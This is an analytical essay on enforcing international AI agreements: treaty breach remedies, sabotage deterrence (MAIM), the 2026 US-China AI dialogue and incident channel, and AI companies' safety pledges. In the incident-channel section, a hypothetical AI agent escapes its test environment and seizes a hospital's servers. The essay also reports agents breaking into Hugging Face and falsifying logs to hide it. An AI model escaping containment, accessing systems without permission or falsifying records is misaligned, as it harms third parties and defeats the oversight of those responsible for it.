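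These trends are a particular problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. In Gan's example, cooperation would break down long before five years, even at half the cost of monitoring. If both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts 25.5 months instead of about 19, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting.

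These illustrative numbers suggest that a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on new chips, though they don't show that it would fail. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back any particular AI capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

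## What would follow a breach?

No court can order an ally to fight, and an abandoned ally has few ways to punish the one that stayed out. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but in August 1914 it declared itself neutral, arguing that the treaty covered only defensive wars. Nine months later it entered the war on the other side, which had secretly promised it Austrian territory. The treaty included no penalty that Italy's old partners could impose. An ally that breaks its word mainly loses reputation, and other governments decide how much that matters.

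Members of an AI agreement could answer a breach more directly, by ending their own restraint. But this would restart the race they had hoped to avoid. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for joint restraint and 2 for a joint race, each state would get half the payoff it had under the agreement.

A violator might expect its rival to forgive it, because both would gain by returning to joint restraint once the violation is caught. A government that expects forgiveness has little to fear from detection. Members therefore need penalties that hurt the violator without freeing everyone to race, and that are large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating even when detection is uncertain.

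A penalty also has to take effect within the breakout time, and detection uses up part of that time. The table assumes a breakout time of about six months, which is roughly what remains two years into the pause in Gan's example.

| Response | Who could decide | Speed | Could it succeed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any member | Days | Yes, if the breach was a mistake or the violator wants to settle |
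| Suspension for material breach | The injured state, or the other members together | Three months' notice by default, less in an emergency | Perhaps, if the injured state can restart quickly |
| Loss of chips or shared benefits | Chip exporters, or whoever controls the licences | Days to order, but an export ban may take years to hurt | Only if it disables chips the violator already has |
| Sanctions | Individual states or the UN Security Council | Days or weeks to impose, often years to work | Unlikely |
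| Sabotage | One government, in secret | Hours to carry out after long preparation | It could cause a delay |
| Force | The Security Council, or one government acting alone | Hours or days | Yes against known sites, no against hidden ones |

### Complaints, suspension and sanctions

A demand for an explanation works best when the government didn't intend the breach. For example, a company might have hidden a training run from its regulators, and the government could then shut the run down. A deliberate violator would use the talks to gain time. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in their draft treaty in the hope that members would wait for a ruling before using force, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires.

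Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Secretly training a model at 100 times the permitted scale would qualify, but updating a chip register a week late almost certainly would not.

If a treaty has only two members, the injured state can suspend all or part of it on its own. If there are more, the others can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, according to the text reprinted by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments. Article 60 also has a rule that suits arms control, under which any member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a large secret training run could well do.

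The convention's default procedure is slow. Under Article 65, a state must normally give three months' notice, which is half of a six-month breakout time, and if the violator objects, the two states must seek a peaceful settlement. The article makes an exception for "special urgency", and the drafters of an AI agreement could write a faster rule. But suspension only permits the injured state to restart, which its government may not want to do. The United States, for example, kept to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty despite the Krasnoyarsk radar.

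The penalties that Scher and colleagues list don't include letting other members resume training. This fits their view of superintelligence, under which racing in response would only add to the danger. Leaving it out also makes their treaty depend more on harsher penalties.

Taking away chips would hurt the violator without restarting the race. But an export ban would leave it with the chips it already has, which it would use in a breakout lasting a few months. Chips that need regular licences would allow a faster remedy if the violator couldn't bypass the licensing mechanism. Scher and colleagues suggest two cruder ways to make withdrawal harder, which could also punish a breach. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's declared chip clusters, or members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. A government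 might reasonably see the switch as a weapon its rival could use first.

Withholding shared benefits, such as access to another member's models, would be easier to arrange, but it would probably not deter a government that expected to gain dominance from its breach.

Sanctions usually take much longer than six months to change a government's policy. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to detailed limits in July 2015. The Council couldn't impose sanctions on the United States or China, because both have a veto. Either country could sanction the other on its own, at considerable cost to itself.

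### North Korea and Syria

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspectors began work in 1992 and soon suspected that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying partly on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

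The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. That October it instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its final withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

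The Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after it refused the special inspection. Scher and colleagues cite this decision, Resolution 1718, as evidence that leaving a treaty doesn't protect a state from punishment. They concede that the punishment failed. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017 and still has its weapons.

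In Syria, a threat of force produced faster results. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, the government then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to give up the weapons it declared, and the threatened Western strikes did not take place, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). The last of the declared chemicals had left the country by June 2014.

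Syria's declaration was false. It listed 26 locations, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine against civilians after Syria joined. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in April 2017, and again a year later with Britain and France, but neither attack led Syria to make a full declaration.

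In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to take three steps, including declaring its remaining weapons. Syria completed none of them in time, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (JURIST, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*, 2021). The OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

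The suspension came seven and a half years after Syria joined, and Reuters (2026) calls it "largely symbolic". The OPCW had few stronger options. It can't expel a member, as Syria Direct notes, and the Russian and Chinese vetoes made Security Council sanctions unlikely.

Syrian policy changed only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. DW reported that the executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete the three steps first, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The council instead cited "a significant change in circumstances", and on the same day approved plans to destroy some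 of the newly declared weapons.

The two treaties have better records overall than these two cases suggest, since most members have never needed punishing. But North Korea and Syria were weak countries facing much stronger opponents. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China, which are harder to threaten and can block action by the Security Council. A delay of several years would also be too long if the violator needed only months.

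### Protective actions

The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* relies on a faster remedy. Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. The target can be another member or a country that never joined. In the similar version by Scher and colleagues, it can also be a country that has lawfully withdrawn.

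Arms control treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell theirs out because they consider it essential to making the agreement work, and because a written rule can also limit what an attacker may do. Article XII includes these safeguards:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
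- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and targets, and state the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory.
- It must stop once the treaty's inspectors certify that the dangerous work has ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.
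- The treaty's council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise an attacker that went too far.

The safeguards have large gaps. A state can skip sanctions and diplomacy in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and with a breakout time of a few months almost every serious breach would be time-sensitive. The review comes after the attack, too late to undo the damage. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

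Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions. This may be the least credible promise in the draft. A nuclear power whose largest data centre had been blown up would decide for itself whether the attack was measured, so Article XII would be most useful against countries too weak to retaliate.

The legal justification for using force is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but usually not before then. In April 2004 Britain's attorney general told the House of Lords that international law does not allow a pre-emptive strike against a more remote threat. Article XII instead requires the forbidden development to be under way or imminent, even though the harm from a finished superintelligence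 could still be years off.

The Security Council rejected a similar claim in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel had said it was defending itself against a future nuclear weapon. Scher and colleagues offer other precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states are willing to attack a weapons programme, but some international lawyers regard Israel's 2025 strikes as illegal.

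A treaty could partly answer the objection, because a state may consent to foreign military action on its territory, and members would arguably give that consent in advance by signing. But countries outside the treaty would not have consented. If a member withdrew its consent just before an attack, lawyers would disagree about whether its earlier consent still applied. The UN Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty, and most lawyers treat its ban on aggression as a rule that states can't waive by treaty.

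Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. Each reserved the right to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the order the treaty had created. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Its troops are still there, because the treaty's limit on the purpose of intervention did not secure their withdrawal once that purpose was in dispute.

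Security Council authorisation would remove most of the legal difficulty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. Supporters of Article XII can also argue that the law of 1945 was written before anyone expected that a laboratory could endanger everyone. If governments accepted that argument, the law might change, but they would then have to stop other states from using it to justify bombing a biology laboratory or a nuclear power station.

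### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that states are already approaching this situation. It calls the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence that could dominate that power or escape control, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from starting such a project.

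The threats under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) escalate in steps. A state might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities, with each step giving the rival a chance to back down. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

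Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A rival watching from abroad would also have to judge abilities that the developers can't reliably predict. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI treaty's drafters, has argued that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks.

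Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a military response, yet nobody has tested the threat by shutting down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a rival might not notice the start of recursion, whereas a national blackout would be obvious.

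Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. MIRI points out that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts a training run, and that Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games it cites, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but stopped neither.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully attacked, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. Suppose a successful programme is worth 10 and the programme costs 2, while stopping is worth nothing. The state will continue unless sabotage has more than an 80% chance of succeeding. If a successful programme is worth 100, the figure rises to 98%.

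The attacker could strengthen the threat by promising wider damage. If successful sabotage also came with attacks on other property worth 10, the threshold in the first example would fall from 80% to 40%. MIRI thinks states would need to threaten this kind of punishment for MAIM to work, and warns that such punishment would be far more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, which is a more modest claim than the name suggests. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They hope that sabotage will hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system.

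Analysts also disagree about how dangerous the threats themselves are. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could prompt a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find its retaliation less reliable and its attacks harder to trace. The reply is that sabotage can deter a project without retaliation, even if nobody knows who carried it out.

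*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage a possible default outcome, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. In both cases only one side sabotaged the other, so they offer little evidence that two rivals could hold each other back for years.

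Better security could be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protective measures that look like preparation for a race. But developers also need to keep out thieves and terrorists, and much of the security that does this would also keep out a foreign government's saboteurs.

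MIRI doesn't oppose threats as such, but it wants states to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, where a violation is easier to see and stop.

### Sparing facilities that comply

In its simplest form, MAIM is incompatible with a promise not to attack compliant facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt superintelligence projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". A data centre could therefore obey every rule and still become a target because another government saw it as a threat.

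The promise and the threat can coexist if the threat applies only to a breach. The promise then also strengthens the threat, by giving the target a reason to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, which would fit such an arrangement. The agreement could also forbid an attack as long as the accused state admits inspectors on time.

Preparation for sabotage is harder to fit into an agreement. To disrupt a data centre quickly, an intelligence agency may have to break into its computers long before any breach. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such preparation as ordinary work for a military cyber command. The country that owns the data centre would have trouble telling whether the intruder was spying, preparing for a future breach or about to attack. Forbidding these intrusions would make sabotage slower when members needed it, but allowing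 them would require compliant states to accept hostile code in their data centres.

A promise not to bomb compliant sites would also be much easier to monitor than a promise not to sabotage them. Everyone would know that a missile had hit a data centre, and usually who had fired it. A failed training run might result from sabotage, faulty chips or a programmer's mistake. The secrecy that lets a state sabotage a violator without openly starting a war would also let it break its promise not to sabotage compliant sites.

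## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. They had also said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials describe a newer promise about military decisions in general. Neither government had accepted a limit on building frontier AI.

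The table classifies the main items as consultation, assurance or restraint. Restraint here means a limit on what a country may build or do with AI.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Type | Who has said so publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Assurance, with some restraint on use | Both governments |
| 25 September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Consultation | Both governments |
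| 10 November 2026 | To exchange methods of testing models (expected, not yet agreed) | Consultation | The US Treasury secretary |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | Assurance, with some restraint on use | The US Treasury secretary |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Unclear | President Trump |

A government could keep every one of these promises while training new models as fast as it liked.

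### From Lima to Shenzhen

At a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping promised that a person would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow, because a computer may still analyse the radar data or even recommend a launch. It was also easy to believe, because neither leader wanted to leave that decision to a machine.

The United States and China held one formal meeting on AI, in May 2024, and then went more than two years without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on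 climate.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start AI talks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The details came from trade negotiations in September. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations and held a first session. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington.

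China published its own version the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each creates a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. There is a minor difference in timing, as the American text puts the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November.

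The other difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Both terms refer to the same technology for now, but a binding text would need a definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than today's systems, so a government could later claim that an embarrassing incident did not involve superintelligence.

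The two governments also differ on how the dialogue relates to global governance. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue a pathway to global governance of AI, in which the United Nations should have a central role. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer, but his speech is evidence only of what Washington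 hoped for and does not show that Beijing had agreed to it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

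On the Chinese side, Global Times (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) shows that Xi had used much the same words about human control at the White House in September. His remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but don't confirm it, and they commit China to much less.

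On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration doesn't mention AI, so the three leaders missed an easy chance to bring Russia into the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

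Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", though he had been reluctant to add any in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

### What the public record leaves out

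Neither government has published a signed agreement on these commitments. The September commitments appear in a White House fact sheet and a Chinese list of points of consensus, while the source for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview. These promises are political rather than binding, unless an unreleased text exists.

The September texts also don't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue, but neither government has publicly named the office that would answer a call at night, and a finance ministry doesn't normally investigate computer break-ins. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get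 "a channel rather than a process" if they endorse talks without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

The published texts include no way to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. This is a smaller problem for the incident channel, because the victim of a serious incident will often notice it anyway. The military understanding is much harder to check, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose to fire it. Even a person who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds has arguably been "involved".

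Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's advice. So each government has a reason to keep the promise, because no leader wants to lose command of his army, though it also has a reason to stretch the meaning of "involved" once the other side gets faster. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

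### What an incident channel needs

A government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. Under a voluntary promise, such as the accord American companies signed at the White House in September, a company can more easily withhold a report that would embarrass it.

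The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings, but officials who receive a notice every day may stop reading them. Limiting notices to serious harm would make them much less frequent, but some would arrive after the damage had occurred.

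Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, since a government that has ordered an attack won't report it. The channel could still help with attacks by criminals, whom both governments would like to stop. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

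Whoever takes the call also needs technical knowledge. Triolo suggests dedicated staff in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would work better if they already knew their counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes this argument and says that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

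### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and on a Saturday night the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu to find spare computing power. It takes over the hospital's servers, so doctors cannot open patients' records and the hospital starts turning ambulances away.

The company may not know what its AI has done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to VOA, so a developer can't simply trust its own records. If the company does notice, a law requiring it to report to Washington within hours would get the news there quickly. Without such a law, its lawyers might prefer to investigate first.

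A rule based on harm might not yet require American officials to call Beijing, because the company can see that its agent has entered a foreign network but may not know that ambulances are driving away. If the rule were based on unauthorised access, they would call at once and tell Beijing when the break-in began, which internet addresses the agent used and how to remove the agent. The hospital's engineers would need this information in Chinese, in time to act on it.

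Some of the information the engineers need is dangerous to share. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full description would help the hospital close it, but Chinese intelligence could use the same flaw against targets elsewhere before anyone fixed it. The Americans might send instructions for blocking the agent and leave out how it got in. The Chinese side might not want foreign investigators inspecting a hospital network. Officials could agree on the form of such a report in advance, but would struggle to do so while patients waited.

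Chinese officials would also have to decide whether the break-in was an accident. Suppose they initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If they think the United States would report 90% of accidents, but would also claim an accident after 60% of its deliberate attacks, the call raises their estimate of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If the caller must also hand over logs that would probably expose an attack, and they therefore expect a false claim after only 10% of attacks, the same call raises their estimate to 90%. But the information that makes the report believable may be what the United States most wants to keep secret.

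The published texts set no penalty for the United States if it never called. Chinese investigators would follow the traces to an American data centre and draw their own conclusions. A call can also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The reverse case would be harder if the agent ran on one of the many Chinese models that anyone can download. The Chinese developer might have no logs and no way to switch the agent off, and the person running it could be in a third country.

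### Chip restrictions and the reluctance to slow down

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips. The new rules limit remote access to the chips, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis, reports that a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the curbs would test the two countries' fragile détente.

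Bessent saw no conflict, and said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Rivals can indeed warn each other of accidents while competing hard, but Chinese officials would now find it harder to believe a promise not to exploit a lead in AI. Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that Washington doesn't plan to give it up.

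The United States might one day offer to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint. But the restrictions might also make that restraint harder to verify. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under licence, as they try to build up their own supply. If they succeed, inspectors who hoped to track new chips from a few known factories would need access to Chinese factories as well. Trump said on 20 November that if America didn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", though he also said he would accept selling none.

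Neither government wants to slow AI development. Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, and before the September summit he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Chinese leaders sound keener on rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in 2025 for a global framework "as soon as possible". But supporting rules does not mean supporting slower development, and Xi speaks of developing AI under human control. This reluctance rules out a limit on training but not an incident channel, which does not slow either side's progress.

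### A beginning, or close to the limit?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship will allow. He sees cooperation as difficult because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that the summits had served Xi's aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk.

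Others think a modest start is worthwhile. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each government explained how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home, and Sisson thinks even a small agreement could lead to more. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

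But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The AI talks of May 2024 did not become regular meetings either. McGuire's reading fits what the governments have published so far, but the ten weeks since September are too short a period to test the hopeful reading. Named offices, a written threshold or a practice call would support the hopeful reading. Neither government appears to have announced any of these, or a November session of the dialogue separate from the leaders' meeting.

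Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. Since Shenzhen, previews of the meeting have mainly covered trade. AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, expects the leaders to address tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters not to expect much progress beyond stability, "and that's enough".

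The truce matters for AI because He and Bessent run the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. If the consultations broke down, the dialogue could stop too, and the incident channel might never get an office or a telephone number.

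## Can rival AI companies bind themselves to one another?

Rival AI companies, unlike most rival states, can take one another to court over a broken promise. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract agreeing not to start a very large training run before June. If Anthropic suspected OpenAI of a breach, it could sue. A judge could make OpenAI hand over its internal records, stop the run and pay for the damage.

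A contract between rival AI companies to hold back their products would probably be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and courts don't enforce illegal contracts. So although AI companies, unlike states, have courts to enforce their agreements, they may be unable to use them for the promise they most need. So far they have mainly relied on public statements.

### What became of the pledges

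In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. In 2026 it was still competing with every other leading developer.

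Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's new policy is easier to believe, since few companies would pause while others overtook them, but it gives rivals almost no reassurance in a close race, when they most need it.

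In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made no commitments themselves. They also disagreed about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

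In an essay of 12 September, Amodei turned the idea into three steps: outside evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and a global agreement. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

Altman and Hassabis backed Amodei, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would not reassure competitors, who would find it harder to respond in time to progress they could not see.

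Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only part of these replies that an outsider could easily check.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. The arrangement is useful to a competitor only if the evaluator can recognise a broken promise and tell someone outside the company.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's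 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the six have signed binding agreements and can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

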